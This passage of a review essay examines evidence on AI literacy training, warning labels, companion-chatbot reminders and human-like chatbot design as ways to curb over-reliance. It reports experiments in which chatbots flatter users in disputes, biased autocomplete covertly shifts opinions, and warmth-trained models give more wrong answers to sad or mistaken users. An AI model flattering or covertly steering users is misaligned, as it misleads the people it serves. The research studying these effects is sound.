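The larger problem is that Farach and colleagues did not measure over-reliance. They graded the documents and asked employees about their beliefs and experience, but they didn't test whether anyone caught Copilot's mistakes. The study also had no untrained group. Training staff to see a chatbot as a partner might help them question its answers, since it teaches them to keep the conversation going, but it might equally make them trust the chatbot more.

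The event also showed how easily workplace plans go wrong. Earlier in the day, pairs in the thought-partner group were supposed to discuss a task by video and have Copilot draft a plan from the transcript. Of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner, and only 37 worked with Copilot as the researchers intended. Employers who rely on a training provider's description of a course may therefore know little about what their staff did.

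Medical schools and hospitals already test trainees on made-up cases, which could make it easier to gather evidence on over-reliance. But *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for medical students, notes that research on automation bias at that stage of training remains limited.

According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, a proper trial would randomly assign people to practical teaching, teaching that only explains the facts, or no teaching. Researchers would then record what people do with AI after a delay, and check whether a lesson about one kind of error protects against others.

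Such a trial would also have to be large. If AI training changed behaviour about as much as the average financial education programme, by a d of 0.1, researchers would need roughly 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A trial the size of the one at Gap would have that chance only if the effect were about three times as large, and one the size of the Estonian study only if it were more than nine times as large. Small trials are therefore weak evidence that training is useless when they find no effect, and they probably overestimate any benefit they find.

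A company with several thousand staff could run a suitable trial at modest cost, because it already has to support their AI literacy. It could randomly assign half of them to be trained in January and the other half in July. In June it could give everyone the same practice tasks, with right and wrong answers from the chatbot they use at work. It could then compare how many right answers and how many wrong answers each group accepted. Smaller organisations could pool their results. The European Commission and the member states, which now have a duty to help organisations comply with Article 4, could supply the tasks and collect the data.

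## Whether telling users "this is AI" or "this may be wrong" changes what they do

A notice is much easier to test than a course, because researchers can show it to one group but not another and compare them on the same day. In the experiments so far, simply telling users that a chatbot is AI has had very little effect. Warnings about a particular fault lower people's opinion of the system, but have changed their decisions in some experiments and not in others. These warnings can also lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

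### A warning above a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested notices much like those that lawmakers now require. The 2,610 participants had all been in one of four kinds of real dispute, including disputes over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each discussed their dispute over eight messages with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Cheng and colleagues had already found that sycophantic advice makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

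One group saw no banner, and the others saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat throughout. The mildest read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The next also carried the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The most severe added a mention of harm to people's relationships and well-being. After the chat, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

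The table gives each banner's effect as a d, compared with no banner. A minus sign means a lower rating.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Its objectivity | Wish to use it again | Belief of being in the right | Wish to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
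| Sycophancy and its harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two sycophancy warnings significantly lowered trust, perceived objectivity and the wish to return, but only slightly. The largest effect was on trust (d = −0.18). About 57% of people who saw no banner trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning did, compared with the 50% expected if the warning had no effect. Neither warning significantly changed how right people felt or how much they wanted to make amends.

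The warnings may still have influenced people's judgement. The researchers decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would not matter. The results rule out an increase of 0.15 or more in the wish to make amends from the plain notice and the most severe banner, but not quite from the sycophancy warning. They are compatible with either sycophancy warning reducing people's belief that they were in the right by about 0.2. The estimated reductions in that belief, 0.08 and 0.09, are not much smaller than the fall in perceived objectivity. The contrast in the paper's title between perception and influence is therefore clear for making amends but less certain for feeling in the right.

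The experiment has other limits. It covered only one conversation, so it cannot show what happens once people become habituated. Participants reported what they thought they should do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Every participant talked to a chatbot that always took their side, so the results don't show whether a warning would make people discount fair advice from a more balanced chatbot. Most participants probably assumed from the start that they were talking to software, in which case they learned nothing from the plain notice. The notice might have more effect on people who believe they are talking to a person.

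Ibrahim and colleagues mention a similar result. In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

### Why distrust might not change anyone's mind

The researchers suggest three reasons why people could trust the chatbot less and still be influenced by it. One is that a warning affects what people think of the chatbot when they reflect on it, while flattery works through feelings. No banner significantly lowered participants' ratings of how far the chatbot made them feel understood, validated and cared for. The explanation fits earlier research, which found that flattery from another person can affect people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere.

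Another possibility is that people believed the warning but did not apply it to themselves. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A banner that describes what the chatbot "may" do allows this, since each user can conclude that the chatbot agreed with her because she was right.

The researchers also suggest that a warning might give people a false sense of understanding the system, which could make them rely on it more. This is their least convincing explanation. In one of the two studies they cite for it, Puppart and Aru's experiment with Estonian students, reading about ChatGPT's faults made students rely on it less.

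This experiment did not directly test any of these explanations, and a simpler one may account for much of the result. The chatbot mostly agreed with a view the user already held. Suppose a woman believes she was right to leave her sister out of a family dinner, and a chatbot agrees. If a banner then persuades her to ignore the chatbot completely, she will probably still think she was right, because the banner gave her no reason to doubt her own judgment.

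### A reminder to check the answer

Warnings seem more useful when the system's advice differs from the user's own answer. In an experiment with logic questions and jars, Bo and colleagues compared a disclaimer with two alternatives, colouring words and withholding answers. The disclaimer appeared under every answer and read, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", along with a warning that the chatbot might not know the full context.

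The table leaves out cases where the participant had already given the same answer as the model. The ratio is the rate of taking right advice divided by the rate of taking wrong advice. A higher ratio means participants were better at telling right advice from wrong, and 1 means they took both equally often. For the jars, "taking" advice means moving one's answer more than halfway towards it.

| Advice shown | Right advice taken, logic | Wrong advice taken, logic | Ratio, logic | Ratio, jars |
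|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 1.01 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance in at least some comparisons. Only the disclaimer, the simplest of the three, significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. People who saw it spent about as long on the advice as people who saw unmodified advice, whereas withholding the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the jars.

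With the disclaimer, people's confidence on the logic questions also rose less after they followed wrong advice than after they followed right advice, which gives them some chance of noticing a mistake. But across all the groups, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the model than after a correct one. Colouring the uncertain words made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful but did not make them significantly better at judging it.

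The good result for the disclaimer needs confirmation. The researchers compared the ratio 12 times, counting three ways of scoring the jars, and this was the only significant difference (p = .04), so it could easily have arisen by chance. An earlier classroom study that they cite found that a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on wrong guidance, which makes chance a little less likely.

Better reliance also did little for people's scores. Participants got only 36% of the logic questions right on their own, so those who rejected wrong advice often returned to a wrong answer of their own. After seeing the advice, they got 46% right. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen the correct answer when either their own answer or the advice was correct.

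On the jars, the disclaimer had a narrower effect. It reduced the share of people who almost completely adopted bad advice from 32% to 21%, but did not significantly change how many moved at least partway towards it. Colouring the uncertain words had a worse result on the same measure, reducing the share who almost completely adopted good advice from 47% to 30%.

Bo and colleagues do not expect a fixed disclaimer to work for long. They think it would best suit new or occasional users, such as students who sometimes consult a tutoring chatbot. Their participants knew they were in an experiment and earned a bonus for correct answers, so they had more reason to follow the disclaimer than most people have at home.

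### When the right answer is in plain sight

If warnings work by prompting people to check, they should work best where checking is easiest. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings on a task almost anyone can do. Participants looked at pictures of fictitious tissue with dark and light cells, and classified each one as diseased or healthy according to which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled each picture. Its label was always wrong when the colours were split 60 to 40 in a particular direction, and right otherwise. Later the researchers switched the AI off to see whether participants would repeat its mistake on their own.

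In two of the three experiments, some participants first read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the pictures that the AI got wrong.

| | Warned | Not warned | No AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 people, with AI | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| The same people, AI off | 14% | 28% | Not tested |
| 243 people, with AI | 32% | 35% | 4% |
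| The same people, AI off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

The warning significantly reduced errors among the 198 people. In a repeat of the experiment with 243 others, the warning made no clear difference while the AI was on. People with the AI's help made about eight times as many errors on these pictures as people without it, whether or not they had read the warning.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the repeat experiment still protected people after the AI was off. They base this on the finding that warned participants no longer differed significantly from those who had never had AI help, while unwarned participants did. The evidence for lasting protection is weaker than they suggest, because warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly from each other, and that comparison is the direct test of the warning's effect.

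The wording of an accuracy figure might matter too. In an experiment with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the misleading pictures while the AI was on. Those who read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those given no figure misclassified 29%. Based on these results, the paper recommends stressing the error rate. However, the difference between the two wordings was not significant, and the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no figure only in the second half of the AI-assisted stage.

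Encouragingly, the figures did not appear to make students reject correct recommendations. The students could see the right answer for themselves, so doubting the AI did them no harm.

People can also notice a system's errors and follow them anyway. In the experiment with 243 people, more than 80% of those with AI help said they had detected errors, and their average estimate of the error rate was close to the actual rate. They still accepted about a third of the AI's wrong labels. These people would have learned little from a notice stating the error rate.

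### Factual answers and personal judgements

The disclaimer on the logic questions and the banner above the flattering chatbot had different results, and the tasks differed in several ways that could explain this. One is how easily people could check the answers. Someone who doubts an answer to a logic question can reread the question and compare the options, while someone who doubts advice about a quarrel has only her own memory of it, not the other side's account. The jar task supports this explanation, because many of the beans were hidden, so nobody could count them, and the disclaimer did not improve people's discrimination there.

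Another difference is that the disclaimer included an instruction to verify the information, while the sycophancy warnings described a fault and left users to decide what to do about it. A sycophancy warning could also include an instruction, such as to ask the chatbot to argue the other person's case. Neither experiment tested that, and users might ignore the instruction.

Another difference is that participants in the logic experiment had already committed to an answer that conflicted with the model's, so rejecting its advice changed the result. In the quarrel experiment, the chatbot usually agreed with the participants, so they could reject its opinion and still hold the same view.

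There may also be little difference to explain. The disclaimer's benefit was only just statistically significant, and the replication with tissue pictures shows that a warning can work once and then make no clear difference with a similar number of people. A single experiment that gave the same warning to people with factual questions and people with personal ones would be a much better test than comparing two studies with different participants, measures and wording.

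### Labels on persuasive text

Many people read AI-generated opinions as finished text, not in a conversation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

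The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their views moved about as far as those of people who saw no label. The results rule out the label reducing support by more than about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older participants were a partial exception, since messages with the AI label persuaded them less than messages with the human label.

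The word "expert" may have made the AI label more flattering than a legal notice would be. The researchers also chose policies that few people have firm views on, and wrote messages that relied on evidence rather than personal stories. They suggest that readers may judge a factual argument by its content regardless of who wrote it, and that a label might matter more on a message that sounded personal.

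Other experiments have found that labels lower people's ratings of AI-generated text, but a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean less influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label as less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. In another, people liked health messages less when they thought AI had written them. In a third, people who learned that advice came from AI rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share it. The quarrel experiment found much the same difference between ratings and influence.

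A warning can fail even when it states outright that the system is biased. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had people write short essays with an AI tool that suggested sentence continuations favouring one side of the issue. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in an experiment with 1,485 people, the suggestions moved opinions on standardised testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words.

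The researchers then tested warnings with 1,097 people who had stated their opinions weeks earlier. These participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some of them before they wrote that the AI's suggestions were biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

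The act of writing may have changed these people's views more than the tool's arguments did. When other participants read the same arguments as a list before writing, their opinions moved less. Someone who has just typed three sentences in favour of fracking may infer that she supports it, or may adjust her opinion to match her words. If so, telling her afterwards that the tool was biased comes too late, because she has already written the sentences. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better next to the suggestions while people write. The banner in the quarrel experiment was visible throughout and did not reliably help, but that task was very different.

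### A warning that works can block good advice

The warnings with the clearest effect on people's opinions gave them a reason to argue with the chatbot. Orchinik and Rand's four-sentence warning that a chatbot might be trying to persuade people cut the chatbot's influence on their political views by about half. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a smaller effect from accusing the chatbot of party bias.

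Researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a government budget works like a household's. They instructed ChatGPT to persuade each person of the economists' view and to stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that the system's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message also suggested that the head of OpenAI had ties to that party, and included a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

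The conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the stronger warning. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% after the stronger one. In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. A vaguer notice, that AI models can have biases which companies try to correct, had significantly less effect than either accusation.

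In this experiment, the chatbot was right by the economists' standard, and the warning left people worse informed because those who distrusted the chatbot kept more of their mistaken beliefs. The same distrust would have protected them from a chatbot that spread falsehoods, but users can't tell from a warning that a chatbot "may be biased" which kind they are using.

These results also help explain why a warning can reduce persuasion but fail against flattery. A person who distrusts a chatbot that disagrees with her can resist it by keeping her own view, but keeping her view doesn't protect her from a chatbot that agrees with her. This explanation fits the writing assistant less well, because it pushed many people away from their earlier opinions and the warning still failed, perhaps because there was no opponent to argue with.

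### Whether reminders could harm companion users

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that the now-required repeated reminders to companion chatbot users that they're talking to a chatbot may not work and could make matters worse. Their opinion article appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. It draws on existing research about relationships with chatbots and did not test reminders.

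Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, like Frei and Sparzynski, start from the point that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway, as several studies have found. They also explain how a reminder could backfire. Many users confide in a chatbot because they expect that, unlike a person, it will not judge them, tease them or tell people at school or work. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder that the listener is a machine could encourage the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent.

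They also expect some users to find reminders painful. Research on what they call the "bittersweet paradox" describes people who take comfort in a chatbot but are sad because they know it is artificial. Reminding a lonely person that her only source of support is not human may make her feel more alone. In extreme cases, the researchers fear that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality.

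Some of these claims are much better supported than others. There is good evidence that users already know they are talking to an AI, which fits the failure of the plain AI banner in the quarrel experiment. The claim that reminders deepen attachment combines two findings, that people confide more readily in machines and that confiding builds closeness, but neither shows that reminders make people confide more. The claim is also in tension with the evidence that users already know, because a reminder that tells them nothing new can increase confiding only by bringing a known fact to mind, and that fact might equally lead them to withdraw.

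There is very little evidence for the fear that reminders could lead to suicide. The researchers point to one young person who died and whose final message mentioned joining the chatbot. In *Ask the expert* (2026), Higley's interview with Campos-Castillo, Campos-Castillo discusses two teenagers who seemed interested in "shifting" to other realities. She says it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress caused both. Such cases are a good reason to study the risk before requiring frequent reminders for everyone, but they cannot show how common the harm is or that a reminder has ever caused it.

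Alex Bores, the New York legislator, values the reminder because it interrupts the user, and evidence about what users already know does not refute that. Supporters of reminders can also point to users who are less sure they are talking to an AI, such as young children or people who have begun to doubt it during a long conversation. They can argue, too, that sadness at the reminder is not always harmful, since a user who feels it might close the app and phone a friend, though she might also stay and feel worse.

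Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, so the disagreement is largely about timing. They think a reminder is most likely to hurt when a lonely user is in an emotionally intense conversation, and they want research on when companies should pause reminders. China's rules and Oduro's proposals call for notices in much the same situations, when a user shows signs of dependence or an exchange becomes emotionally heavy.

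Existing experiments offer only indirect evidence. In the quarrel experiment, the plain AI banner did not significantly change how understood and cared for people felt, or their wish to use the chatbot again. But participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes, not to a companion they had known for a year, and the researchers did not measure distress. A 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that an AI label made people feel less heard. Supporters of reminders could argue that this limits attachment, while critics could argue that it takes comfort away from people who have little of it.

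A better test would randomly assign regular users of an AI companion to get no reminders, reminders at fixed intervals, or reminders except during emotional conversations. Over several months, researchers would record how long people used the companion, how much they confided in it, how lonely they felt and how often they saw other people. They would also need a plan for helping anyone who became distressed, and a rule for stopping early if one group did clearly worse.

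Such a trial could give another group a neutral pause of the same length, to separate the effect of the reminder's wording from the effect of the interruption. If the pause worked as well as the reminder, lawmakers could require a break without the sentence that critics fear.

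## Whether changing how the system talks reduces over-reliance

Lawmakers could restrict how a chatbot presents itself instead of requiring a notice, in the hope that people will rely less on a system that seems less human. In experiments so far, a chatbot's name, picture and tone have affected how human it seems but have had little measurable effect on whether people follow its advice. How confident it sounds has a larger effect, although when it expresses doubt, people may reject good advice along with bad. Whether the chatbot agrees with people affects their judgement most.

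### Human-likeness in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The researchers told all participants that they were talking to a chatbot and instructed the chatbot not to claim a body, emotions or other human traits. Even so, almost 68% of participants rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

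This chatbot would have complied with a disclosure duty and a ban on claiming to have feelings, yet most people still found it human-like. The experiment had no comparison group without these measures, so it can't show how much they helped. Frequent AI users found the chatbot no less human-like than others did, which suggests that familiarity alone does not remove the impression.

The figure for consciousness probably overstates what people believed, because participants gave that rating only when researchers asked for it. When they described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5% how fast it replied. These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the comments and agreed only moderately well with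 human coders. But they suggest that a law against chatbots claiming to have feelings would not affect most of what people notice.

A second experiment, with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, varied a chatbot's appearance and delivery separately from its sociability. The more human-like version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The plainer version had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral style. A sociable chatbot expressed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while an unsociable one kept to facts and the task.

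Changing the chatbot's appearance and sociability together raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.386 points on a five-point scale, roughly a third of a standard deviation. Changing appearance alone raised them by 0.204, and changing sociability alone by 0.181. However, participants did not rate the most human-like chatbot as significantly more intelligent or competent than the least human-like one.

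Participants then played a game for real money. Each received 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot, which received triple that amount and decided how much to return. Participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, so sending any was a risk. People who had talked to the most human-like version sent almost exactly as much as those who had talked to the least human-like one (d = 0.002), and the results rule out a difference as large as d = 0.20. The group with the most human-like version wrote more messages during the chat (d = 0.25).

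The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's stated trust, their wish to use the chatbot again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had the human-like appearance without the sociability. Only about 100 people in each country saw each version, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. In Egypt, India and Japan, even the design that combined both did not significantly increase how human the chatbot seemed, so we can learn little from those countries about the effects of greater human-likeness.

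The money game also tests over-reliance only indirectly. Sending points to a chatbot is different from accepting its wrong answer about a medicine, and nobody in the experiment asked for advice with serious consequences. Even the plainest version was a fluent language model, so a bigger change might have had a bigger effect. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the work there. They state that the company had no part in the design or analysis.

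### A name, a photo and a way of writing

Some of the cues that lawmakers might think of first seem to have the least effect. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, most of them American, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. They randomly assigned the chatbot a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly or detached writing style.

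Friendly writing raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo raised them by 0.20, a borderline result, and the name made no difference. The gap between writing and photo is small enough to be chance, so the evidence that writing matters more than a photo is weaker than the evidence that a name has little effect.

None of the cues significantly changed people's trust in the chatbot's competence or goodwill. People who saw it as more human-like did trust it more, and the researchers conclude from this that seeming human-like makes its advice seem less risky. But they controlled only the cues, not how human-like people found the chatbot, and people who are inclined to trust machines may also be inclined to see them as human. A regulator, too, can only change the cues, which had no significant effect on trust in this experiment. The researchers also didn't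 measure whether anyone would have invested the money.

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) found 11 papers that proposed changes to a system's output to make it seem less human, but only five had tested whether the changes worked. The researchers then asked 350 people to edit chatbot replies to sound less human-like. At least one reader found something human-like in about 80% of the replies. Some readers objected to apologies and friendliness, while others pointed to long answers that weighed several considerations, even though weighing considerations often makes an answer useful.

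### Warmth and personal references

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, came closer to measuring reliance. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether an imaginary city should approve a budget experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. Participants then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The assistant was warm to some participants, with greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained its points with examples from their job or hobbies. It made the same arguments to everyone.

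Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Neither warmth nor personal references detectably affected these decisions. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget approved it afterward.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive by another measure. It lowered people's confidence in the experts by about seven points more, on a 100-point scale, than an assistant that was only warm or only personal. The assistant that was both warm and personal lowered it about as much as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent.

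A law that required a plainer manner would therefore have protected nobody in this experiment. But the task had no correct answer, so the experiment measured reliance, not over-reliance. Every participant talked to an assistant, so the results also can't show how many would have changed their minds without one. Participants faced no consequences for a poor decision. Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which warmth made people who were very uncertain accept AI answers more often.

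The experiment also found that people who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. This suggests that literacy mandates may not reduce over-reliance. However, like the similar findings about overconfidence, this is a correlation, and nobody in the experiment received training.

An older experiment did find a small effect of friendliness. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed people trivia questions with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply. Participants could rely on the hidden answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" increased reliance by 1.68% on average. The experiment had only 50 participants, and people who cannot see the answer may pay unusual attention to the words around it.

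How much people relied on the chatbot in that experiment varied mainly with how competent they thought it was. This may explain why human-like design has had so little effect in other studies. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made their chatbot seem more human but not more competent, and people did not trust it with any more money. A human photo may matter more when it suggests expertise, as a picture of someone in a doctor's coat might, but none of these experiments tested that.

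One change in presentation did reduce reliance. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as their favourite food, with an AI tool suggesting text. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and trust. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the essay that came from the AI by an average of 20%. It probably made people more cautious in general, since most of the tool's suggestions were neutral towards the values shown. That caution may still be useful in personal writing, where people lose little by ignoring a suggestion.

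### Sounding less sure

A chatbot can limit its expressions of doubt to the answers that need checking, which a fixed notice cannot do. In 2024, *Relying on the Unreliable* reported that language models failed to express uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues note that people rarely override an answer that expresses neither doubt nor certainty.

Kim and colleagues tested a remedy the same year, using a search engine that used a language model to answer medical questions. Yazan and colleagues report that when answers opened with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often. Participants also answered more questions correctly, so the wording seems to have done more than make them cautious.

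Newer results are less consistent. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on where an AI should show doubt, found that expressing doubt about a whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answer. Marking individual words as uncertain increased agreement with the AI, whereas the coloured words in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had reduced it. Another, more structured display made people less likely to click on links or search the web, possibly because they treated the AI's account of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

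The same words can also affect reliance differently depending on the chatbot. In another version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's...", when it came from a chatbot that usually sounded certain than when it came from one that usually sounded unsure. People seem to judge a phrase against how that system usually talks, so a law that prescribed particular words would not ensure that readers understood them the same way in every chatbot.

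Expressed doubt is useful only to the extent that the model attaches it to wrong answers more often than to right ones. If the user in the first section's example rejects every answer that the chatbot marks as doubtful and treats the others as before, she answers the doubtful questions herself and still gets half of them right.

| Doubt appears on | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total correct (of 100) |
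|---|---|---|
| No answers | 16 | 78 |
| 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones | About 6 | About 79 |
| 4 wrong answers and 16 right ones | About 13 | About 72 |

When the system expresses doubt in the right places, the user avoids most of the errors she would have taken from it, but she gets only one more result right overall because she makes many mistakes of her own. She gets about six fewer right if the doubt is placed at random. Well-placed doubt would help her much more if she could look up the doubtful answers in a reliable source.

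A rule that chatbots must express uncertainty could also conflict with a rule that they must seem less human. Some readers in the *Dehumanizing Machines* study thought "maybe", or even a confidence percentage, made a system seem able to reflect on its own answers. Kim and colleagues found that first-person expressions of doubt reduced reliance more than impersonal ones. If a law banned chatbots from using "I" so that they seemed less human, it would also ban the more effective wording.

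These experiments change one feature at a time, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, points out that people meet many cues at once. For example, an expression of doubt may appear beside a citation, and earlier research found that citations can increase trust even when the source gives the claim little support.

### When warmth changes the answers

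Warmth can do harm even if it doesn't make people more willing to follow advice, because it can make the advice worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the AI's replies in real conversations to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five language models on the rewritten conversations. They then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

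The warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models', and the increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. Warmth may therefore reduce accuracy most for the people most likely to want it.

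Three of the models also went through the same training with replies in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process probably did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The cold and warm replies may have differed in more than tone, however. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, reduced accuracy less, and less consistently.

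Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not people, but their result shows why an experiment on reliance could miss the damage. Suppose a warmer model gives the user in the first section's example 27 wrong answers in 100 instead of 20, and she still accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. She now accepts about 22 wrong answers instead of 16, and her correct results fall from 78 to 72, but her rate of over-reliance stays at 80%.

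Regulators could also miss this loss of accuracy. On widely used tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest model, which did worse on one test. A provider could therefore report good scores for a companion chatbot that was less accurate with unhappy users.

A rule that only removed emojis and greetings from finished replies would not solve this problem, because the wrong answers would remain. The provider would have to check whether training for warmth had changed the model's answers, and correct them if it had. If the provider could make the model both warm and accurate, these results would give little reason to object to the warmth.

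### Agreement

Sycophancy has the clearest effects on users' judgement. Cheng and colleagues measured these effects in three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute taken from an online forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. One of these two was the experiment described earlier, in which the advice was labelled as coming from AI or a human. In the third, participants discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot over eight messages.

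The table shows the difference between people who got agreement and people who got criticism, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

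Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. These messages are closer to behaviour than ratings are, although apologising in an imagined dispute is not the same as apologising in a real one.

The first of these experiments compared the effects of what the chatbot said and how it said it. The researchers kept the verdict in the replies the same but changed the tone from machine-like to that of a close friend. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changes of style are "unlikely to be effective as interventions".

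Changing the chatbot's verdict also had a much larger effect than warning people about it. By a rough calculation, changing the verdict in the live chat had an effect of about d = 0.6 on how much people felt they were in the right and about d = 0.26 on making amends. In a later experiment with similar disputes and the same instructions to the flattering chatbot, banners warning of sycophancy changed those ratings by less than 0.1.

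That comparison exaggerates what a realistic rule would achieve. According to their earlier account of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from harsh criticism making people feel worse about themselves, rather than from flattery making them feel better. A balanced chatbot's results would probably fall between those of the flattering and critical ones.

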